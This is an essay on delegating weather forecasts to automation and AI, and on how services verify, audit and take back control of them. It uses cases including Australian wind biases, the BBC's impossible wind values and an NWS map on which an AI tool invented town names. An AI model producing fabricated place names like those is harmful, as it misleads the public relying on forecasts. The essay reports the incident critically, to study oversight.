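The forecasters are right that the blend describes the afternoon poorly. But nobody knows that the change will come at exactly 4 pm, and a scenario that puts it then could leave the crew unprepared at 2. The crew should get a forecast of a sharp change between 2 and 6 pm. Just and Foley expect forecasts to move from single values towards probabilities, which would answer the forecasters' objection better than defending the blend or returning to a single scenario.

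Forecasters also doubt the observations that services use to judge them, so the Australian Bureau checks its forecasts against weather stations rather than a gridded analysis. A later case showed that its forecasters had good reason to be wary of the analysis. Automated wind forecasts for southwestern Western Australia were regularly too low. Loveday and colleagues traced the fault to readings from other organisations' weather stations that measured wind at non-standard heights. These readings had contaminated the analysis that the software used to correct its forecasts.

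Once forecasters knew about the fault, they corrected for it. In the winter of 2023, this improved the official wind forecasts at short range by roughly one to two lead days of skill. Checks against the same analysis could have hidden the fault. The Bureau made its checks more reliable and easier to trust by listening to the forecasters' objection.

### What is known about the public

The interviews, logs and trial all concern professionals. The public usually sees only the finished forecast and may not know whether a person has edited it.

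Weather services' statements show what they think will reassure the public, but not whether it does. The Met Office insists on verification, and the Australian Bureau promised that local experts would see every local forecast. At a Met Office event, Matthew Chantry, who leads machine learning at ECMWF, said the centre was not asking people to abandon what they trust, and the panel agreed that physics-based systems should continue alongside AI in the coming years.

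People also have little chance of judging accuracy from their own experience. Suppose a service replaces edited forecasts that are seriously wrong on 5 percent of days with automated ones that are seriously wrong on 4 percent. Someone who checks the forecast every day will see about 18 bad forecasts in the year before the change and 15 in the year after. Chance can easily move either number up or down by four, so they could see more bad forecasts after the change than before it. One bad forecast on an important day, such as a wedding, may also affect their trust more than the improvement does.

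General research on AI offers some hints. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked people recruited online to rate imaginary decisions involving AI, such as a meal plan or a prison sentence. Each participant rated two descriptions, and the researchers analyzed responses from the 320 who passed simple attention checks. The descriptions varied in seven ways, including whether a person or the AI made the final decision and whether anyone could see how the model had reached its recommendation.

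Participants in Ashoori and Weisz's study gave higher trust ratings when the model was open to inspection and when information about its training and testing would be available. But they were only promised this information and saw no accuracy figure, so their ratings rose without any evidence that the model was good. A weather service that promises transparency might gain trust in the same way, whether or not its forecasts are good enough to justify it. Ashoori and Weisz also ask whether trust in AI is always desirable.

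In the experiment, the effect of having a person make the final decision depended on other details, such as whether the model's confidence was visible. Adding a forecaster's name may therefore not always reassure people. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it didn't involve weather and the people in its descriptions had no names. Participants also didn't live with the results of a decision, so their ratings don't show how people react when an AI forecast is wrong.

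A weather service could test both questions. It could show two groups the same series of forecasts, including the same serious error, and attribute them to software for one group and to a named forecaster for the other. It could then give everyone a decision with a small amount of money at stake and see who still acted on the forecast. This would measure behaviour, and comparing the groups would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the error.

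### What each kind of evidence can justify

Average scores are the best reason to delegate a large group of similar forecasts to automation. If unedited temperature forecasts have scored as well as edited ones over several dry seasons, a service has good grounds to leave them unedited in the next dry season. The scores apply only to the weather element, season, region, lead time and software version that the service tested. They don't show whether tomorrow's forecast is an exception, and an average over ordinary days is little guide to accuracy in extreme heat.

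Case studies can show how a system fails, but a different case can lead to the opposite conclusion. Göcke and colleagues describe four forecasts of Typhoon Sinlaku, which crossed the western Pacific in April 2026. AICON's track was better than ICON's in the forecasts that started on 9 and 10 April, while the storm was still fairly weak. The typhoon then intensified rapidly, and ICON did better in the forecasts from 11 and 12 April. Someone who examined only the first two forecasts could conclude that AICON was the model to follow for typhoons. AICON's tracks may get worse when a storm intensifies quickly, but one typhoon isn't enough evidence to tell.

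Australian forecasters use the dashboards to look for errors at particular stations on particular days. They then often recalculate the scores over many dates to see whether an error is systematic and justifies a change.

Explanations of a model's output help people investigate a surprising forecast. One forecaster in the study by Cains and colleagues noticed a likely supercell in an unexpected place, behind the main line of storms, and wanted to see which inputs had produced it. An explanation could show that the model relied on a faulty value, which would justify setting the forecast aside. A sensible explanation is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because a model can use the right variables and still misjudge the storm. The explanation may also make a wrong forecast more convincing.

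Hands-on trials show things that scores can't, such as whether the guidance arrives in time and whether people understand the display. They are less good at finding rare failures. If a system fails seriously with probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that a forecaster sees no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an automated system fails in 5 percent of cases, a forecaster who tries it 20 times has a 36 percent chance of seeing no failures. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes 59 cases, or 299 if the failure rate is 1 percent. Even a daily trial of six months, like the German one, would have about a 16 percent chance of missing a fault that causes a bad forecast one day in a hundred. A town with three dangerously hot days a year would need about 20 summers to provide 59 cases. For such rare weather, a service also has to test the system on past events, and count both false alarms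 and misses.

A trial can also measure trust if forecasters write down, before the weather happens, which model they would follow and how sure they are. Suppose they choose the AI model on 40 of the days when it disagrees with the physics-based one, and say they are 80 percent sure each time. If the AI model does better on about 32 of those days, their trust was about right. If it does better on only 20, they trusted it too much, and the service would know this before putting the model into operation.

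## Checking delegated forecasts and taking back control

A trial tests an automated forecast as it is before launch. The input data, model and display software can all change after a service delegates the forecast, when forecasters are also paying less attention to the result. The service therefore needs ways to detect when the forecast is no longer good enough to issue unedited.

### Bad wind readings in Western Australia

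The automated winds in southwestern Western Australia, which were too low because of readings from instruments at non-standard heights, show how bad input can spoil a forecast without making it look odd. Height matters because friction slows the wind near the ground. A common approximation for the wind speed u at a height of z metres is:

u(z) = u(10) × ln(z / z₀) / ln(10 / z₀)

z₀ is the roughness length of the surface, about 0.03 metres for open grassland. If the wind is 30 km/h at the standard height of 10 metres, an instrument at 3 metres reads about 24 km/h. Software trained on this instrument's readings will treat a correct forecast of 30 km/h as too high and lower it.

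A forecast of 24 km/h looks plausible on its own. According to Loveday and colleagues, the low bias showed up on the Jive dashboards. Forecasters then raised the winds systematically, guided by the measured bias. Weather models have historically gained about one lead day per decade, so at that rate the forecasters' gain of roughly one to two lead days equalled ten to twenty years of model development.

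Loveday and colleagues cite this as evidence that people can improve automated forecasts when they know about faults in the data. But as with the rain probabilities, software could have applied the correction once people had found the fault. The forecasters could, however, start correcting before anyone had repaired the automation. Such a correction also needs an end date, because if developers remove the bad readings and forecasters keep adding 6 km/h, a correct forecast of 30 km/h goes out as 36 km/h.

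A daily check can find a persistent bias within days. One method is a running total, which statisticians call a *CUSUM*:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + shortfall − 2)

The shortfall is the observed wind minus the forecast wind, in km/h, averaged over the region's reliable stations. The 2 allows for ordinary error. If the alarm level is 15, a constant shortfall of 6 km/h triggers the alarm on the fourth day. A single day with a shortfall of 10 takes the total only to 8, and four accurate days bring it back to zero. Real errors vary more than this, so the service should choose the alarm level by running the calculation on past forecasts and counting the false alarms.

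The check must also cover the errors that matter most to users. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, compared forecasters with MOS, the statistically corrected guidance of the time, at 16 airports in the western United States from March to September 1976. The forecasters correctly predicted 28 percent of cases with a cloud base below 1,000 feet, compared with 11 percent for MOS. For visibility below 3 miles, the figures were about a third and 13 percent. The two sets of forecasts scored about the same under the National Weather Service's official method. The percentages don't count false alarms, so they don't prove that the forecasters were better overall. But anyone monitoring only the official score would not have known that MOS missed most of the low cloud.

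### Impossible winds on BBC Weather

On 10 October 2024, the BBC's weather app and website showed winds of more than 13,000 mph in London and an overnight temperature of 404 °C in Nottingham. *BBC weather app issues resolved after forecasting ‘hurricane-force winds’* (Clarke, 2024) reports that the BBC blamed the forecasting software of its weather data provider, DTN. The app and website were working normally again by the early hours of 11 October.

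A *plausibility limit* would have caught this. Software could block any wind above 200 mph or any temperature above 50 °C for a British town. The limit belongs at the last step before publication. BBC meteorologist Matt Taylor first described the problem as a data glitch between the suppliers and the app, while the BBC later traced it to DTN's software. A check on the finished page would have caught the error in either case, but a check inside DTN's system would have missed a fault in the transfer.

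The service also has to decide in advance what to show when a value fails the check, such as the last good forecast or a notice that the forecast is unavailable. The Sidmouth Herald reports that the impossible wind speeds were still on the website while the BBC worked on the problem.

The size of the error made it less dangerous. Full Fact's *No, hurricane force winds aren’t forecast across the UK* (2024) found that most people posting about the forecasts seemed to have quickly realised they weren't real. If the fault had only tripled a wind of 9 mph, a forecast of 27 mph would have fallen within any sensible limit, and people would have believed it.

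Comparing the forecast with an independent one could catch smaller errors of this kind. The Met Office's forecast, which the fault did not affect, gave winds of no more than 9 mph for Sidmouth, Exmouth and Honiton. The BBC showed over 2,000 mph, nearly 4,000 mph and over 6,400 mph for the same towns. Software could flag every place where two forecasts differ by much more than usual. A person should then check those places, because the more unusual forecast is sometimes the right one.

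### Invented towns on a wind map

In January 2026, the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10 percent chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts at "Whata Bod", but neither town exists. Mellen, in *‘Whata Bod’*, reports that the Weather Service confirmed that a local office had used AI to create the base map. The AI Incident Database's *General public of Idaho* page dates the incident to 3 January.

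Plausibility limits on the numbers would have missed this fault, since a 10 percent chance of high winds is reasonable. Verification would have missed it too, because the wind forecast may well have been right. Comparing every place name with an official list would have caught it. Software can do this easily with text, but the names on an AI-generated map are part of the image, so the software would first have to convert them to text. It would be simpler to draw the map from a geographic database, which contains only real towns.

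A spokeswoman said the office corrected the map quickly. Mellen reports that the post disappeared on the Monday, the day the *Washington Post* asked about it. According to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*, the replacement also appeared to be AI-generated, though it had fewer errors. A corrected product therefore needs the same check as the original.

The Weather Service also had a warning in November, when its office in Rapid City, South Dakota, posted a forecast image with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini. The agency did not confirm that AI had made the image. A regular review of published graphics could have prompted the agency to check place names before it posted the Missoula map.

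The Missoula case also shows that involving a person does not guarantee that errors are caught. The office chose to use the tool and published the result, but the news reports do not say whether anyone compared the names with a real map. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that people who haven't learned to look for invented names won't realise they are making a mistake.

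### When an upgrade changes the errors

The Australian wind forecasts for high mountain peaks show how a human task can become routine. The Bureau tested software that copied the forecasters' techniques, and the results supported an upgrade that gave forecasters time for other work. The software had better results at longer range, which Loveday and colleagues see as a reason to automate such changes to forecasts instead of relying on forecasters to make them systematically at every lead time.

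But a correction fits one model's errors. A model with a coarse grid flattens mountains, so it may forecast 50 km/h on a peak where the wind will reach 65. Adding 15 km/h fixes this. If a newer model with a finer grid correctly forecasts 65, the same correction raises the forecast to 80. A forecaster who worked on forecasts for the peaks every day would probably notice, but software will keep adding 15 until someone changes it.

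Forecasters' settings can go out of date in the same way. In the earlier example of the tool that stretches rain probabilities, the setting turned 30 percent into 40 and 40 into 50. If an upgrade corrects the guidance from 30 percent to 40, the tool makes the forecast worse by raising it to 50. ECMWF had a similar problem when a more accurate analysis made its AI model's forecasts worse until the developers retrained the model.

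A *parallel run* can reveal these problems. The service runs the old and new versions together, without publishing the new one, and compares their forecasts for the same places and times. It should compare each class of delegated forecasts separately, because a better national average can hide worse wind forecasts for mountain peaks.

The service can also run the new version on past weather, as the Australian Bureau did for the peaks. This covers seasons that a few months of live running would miss. But only live running can show whether data arrive late or the publishing software misreads a new file format, so the service needs both.

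### How much an audit can prove

In a *random audit*, a person examines a random sample of delegated forecasts as the public saw them. This can uncover faults that the usual verification misses, such as text that contradicts the numbers or a bad forecast for a town with no weather station. The auditors should decide what counts as a failure before they look. Otherwise they may excuse errors they would have counted in someone else's forecast.

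If an audit of n independent cases finds no failures, the formula for hands-on trials gives the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 100 cases, the failure rate is below about 3 percent. With none in 300, it is below about 1 percent. Finding a failure or two raises the limit:

| Independent cases | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
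|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

A service that forecasts seven days ahead for 500 towns issues 3,500 daily forecasts each time. Even if an audit of 300 cases finds no failures, up to 1 percent of those forecasts, or 35, could still be seriously wrong.

Related cases prove less. Suppose the 300 cases are ten neighbouring towns on each of 30 days, and failures at any two towns on the same day have a correlation of 0.5. The audit is then worth roughly:

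300 / [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 55 independent cases

Finding no failures in 55 cases suggests only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. Choosing one town a day to check for 300 days gives much stronger evidence, although neighbouring days in a long heatwave resemble each other. At five minutes per case, this audit takes 25 hours a year.

Random samples also contain few dangerous days. If only 20 of the 300 cases involve thunderstorms and none of those forecasts fails, the failure rate in thunderstorms could still be as high as 14 percent. The service should therefore audit extra forecasts of high-impact weather and report those results separately. It should also restart the count after a major upgrade, because the old version's lack of failures is weak evidence about the new one.

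### A condition for returning forecasts to people

When a check finds a fault, somebody has to decide whether forecasters should start editing again. It is better to settle the condition beforehand than to argue about it while bad forecasts are going out. For the Western Australian winds, a service might write:

*Return winter winds in this region to forecasters if the running total passes the alarm level and a corrected forecast would have been more accurate over the past 30 days. Delegate them again when the repaired software has matched the corrected forecasts on a past winter and in 30 days of live running.*

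The rule should also name the person who makes the decision. If a forecast contains impossible values, the service should withdraw it at once instead of waiting 30 days.

The comparison with a corrected forecast matters because a bad automated forecast doesn't prove that a person would do better. In the 2004 Canadian experiment, a crude automatic rule reduced the error more than the meteorologist did, so the sensible response was to improve the software.

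Purcell writes that diagnosing how the models had performed recently was the first task each day and the most difficult part of that experiment. Forecasters who take back a class of forecasts after a long break will not know the guidance's current faults, so they may need days or weeks of practice before their edits improve it. If managers have cut posts because the forecasts no longer needed editing, the office may not have enough staff to take them back.

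### Forecasters who stop noticing

Software can't check for every fault, so services also rely on forecasters to notice when a forecast looks wrong. Automation bias makes them less likely to notice. In 2022, Stuart and colleagues warned that forecasters must watch for automated processes that have gone wrong and recognise unrealistic output, for example when an extreme event has few or no precedents in an AI model's training data. This requires *situational awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what the atmosphere is doing, because forecasters need their own expectation to tell when the guidance is surprising.

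There is little direct evidence of how often forecasters miss such faults. Stuart and colleagues report expert opinion. In the best documented Australian mistake, forecasters did the opposite and changed good temperature forecasts in the Northern Territory. Unnecessary edits may be better documented partly because they leave two forecasts to compare, while an overlooked fault may leave no record.

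Outside weather forecasting, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on people who supervise AI in high-risk settings. These supervisors sometimes accept wrong outputs or override correct ones, but they have also caught some of the machine's errors. Training and displays of the system's confidence have helped only some of the time.

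Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is effective only if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over her own actions and wants to reduce the risk. Control includes being able to pay attention. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. A forecaster watching unedited forecasts through a tropical dry season could have a similar problem.

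Forecasters may also have little incentive to change the guidance. Snellman complained that they were usually criticized if they departed from it and were wrong, but seldom praised if they were right. Under those conditions, leaving the guidance alone is safest for the forecaster even when changing it would be better for the public.

Automation bias can also weaken a system that has several checks. Suppose software catches 90 of 100 faults and an alert forecaster catches half of the remaining ten, so five reach the public. If she assumes the software has caught everything and finds only one of the ten, nine reach the public. A service that tested each check separately would overestimate its protection.

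A service could measure how well forecasters catch faults in automated guidance by having them work through a past shift with a planted fault, such as a front that arrives six hours late, and counting how many notice it before the deadline. The exercise should also include shifts with no fault, or forecasters will learn to suspect all guidance.

Software design may also help. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with at least a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set contains one answer, the software uses it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks outside weather forecasting, limiting people to the proposed answers made the final decisions more accurate. In a winter storm, "snow" could go out automatically, while "rain or freezing rain" would go to a forecaster, who would choose between the two instead of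 approving a finished forecast.

### Snellman's warning and Stern's reply

Snellman warned of "meteorological cancer" in response to managers who wanted to limit forecasters to the first few hours of the forecast and leave the rest to MOS. He predicted that the final forecasts would be significantly worse if forecasters lost most of their role or nobody kept them motivated. He also asked whether a forecaster who merely accepted guidance until a critical situation arose could then perform well, and compared such a forecaster to an athlete who never practises before a big game.

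Snellman's evidence that forecast quality was already falling was weak. The national centre's 30-hour forecasts of surface pressure had improved sharply after 1958, when computer guidance began to arrive in time for forecasters to use it. They stopped improving after 1969 and had become worse by 1974. He thought forecasters might have begun to contribute less, but he acknowledged that the guidance had also stopped improving much and that both explanations were probably partly true.

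Snellman tried a remedy in the National Weather Service's Western Region. From December 1975, the region scored each office's rain probabilities against MOS, ranked the offices by how much they improved on it and sent them the results every week. According to Snellman, the forecasts that winter were the best the region had ever issued, and the forecasters' improvement on MOS in the later forecast periods was larger than ever before. There was no comparison group, and that winter's weather may have suited the forecasters. But if the programme did cause the improvement, the forecasters could not have lost much of their skill and had mostly just stopped using it.

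About 30 years later, Stern, in *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process*, replied that the decline Snellman predicted had not happened. Forecasts had continued to become more accurate, although people were finding it harder to improve on the guidance. This is a good answer to anyone who expects automation to make published forecasts worse. It does not show whether forecasters' own skill fell, because better guidance can make up for worse forecasters. An invented example shows how:

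| Mean squared error | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Automated forecast | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Official forecast | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Forecasters without guidance | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The official forecast improves greatly even though the forecasters become worse at working alone. A service that keeps both the automated and official forecasts would see the forecasters' contribution shrink from 1.0 to 0.2. But their contribution could also shrink if their skill stayed the same and the guidance left them fewer errors to correct. To tell whether their skill has declined, the service needs the measurement in the last row, which requires having people forecast without guidance.

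In *Chuck Doswell comments*, Doswell claims that fewer forecasters have any idea what to do without models. The blog's writer agrees, based on the Weather Service's published forecast discussions. Neither gives forecast scores, and a discussion that relies heavily on models doesn't show how well its author could forecast without them.

Forecasters' unaided skill matters if the guidance fails and they have to work alone. On an ordinary day it matters little, because they would publish a forecast with an error of 5 rather than one with an error of 12.

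### Training when routine work disappears

New forecasters may have fewer chances to develop that skill. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Through Turbulence*, warn that AI may take over routine forecasting, first-pass analysis and routine quality control, which have historically been entry-level work. They fear that weather and climate science could gain senior jobs while losing entry-level ones. They present this as a plausible concern and give no hiring figures to support it. They also say that their experience is mainly in physical science and modelling, so they may know less about forecasting offices.

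Zhang and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, because they think meteorologists' training prepares them for the work hardest to automate, such as judging whether a result makes physical sense and recognising when a model assigns high confidence to a wrong forecast. But if forecasters have learned this judgement partly through routine work, a university course may not replace that experience. Zhang and colleagues see a similar danger in generative AI, which can produce a solution before a student has understood the problem, something they call "useful for shipping but corrosive for learning".

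Auditing could provide some of the missing experience. A new forecaster could examine one delegated forecast a day, explain any large error and discuss it with a senior colleague. The service needs these audits anyway, and they would teach new staff how the automation fails. New staff would still need to practise forecasting without already knowing the outcome.

A service can have its forecasters make a practice forecast before they see the automated guidance. The forecaster studies the satellite images, radar and surface observations, then writes down tomorrow's maximum temperature, chance of rain and strongest wind for one town. After looking at the guidance, she writes a second forecast. The next day, the service scores both alongside the automated forecast.

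The forecast she makes before seeing the guidance gives her practice and measures her unaided skill, and comparing it with the one she makes afterward shows how the guidance changes her mind. If she often abandons a first forecast that was better, she may be giving the guidance too much weight, though this will sometimes happen if the guidance is usually better. The exercise should cover only the first day or two, because nobody can match a model's forecast for five days ahead by studying today's observations.

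Practice forecasts will probably preserve skill, but a service should test this. Half of the forecasters could make them for a year while the others worked as usual, and then both groups could take the planted-fault test. The test should also include a shift without model guidance, to show whether the office could cope with an outage.

Experienced forecasters need time for training too. Stuart and colleagues wrote in 2006 that forecasters did not understand at least some aspects of the models, more because they had no time to learn than because they were unwilling. They recommended that forecasters train throughout their careers, with separate training in diagnosing the weather and in operating the forecasting systems. Automation can free time for this, but managers have to reserve it. Loveday and colleagues report that forecasters at the Australian Bureau have used the time freed by automation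 mainly to help users make decisions.

Daily discussion of the weather map was a part of the old training that required few resources. J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist who had helped develop numerical weather prediction, wrote to Snellman that forecasters no longer held these discussions. He wondered whether younger colleagues, who still learned the theory in training, were gaining the same insight into the atmosphere that his generation had gained through daily discussion.
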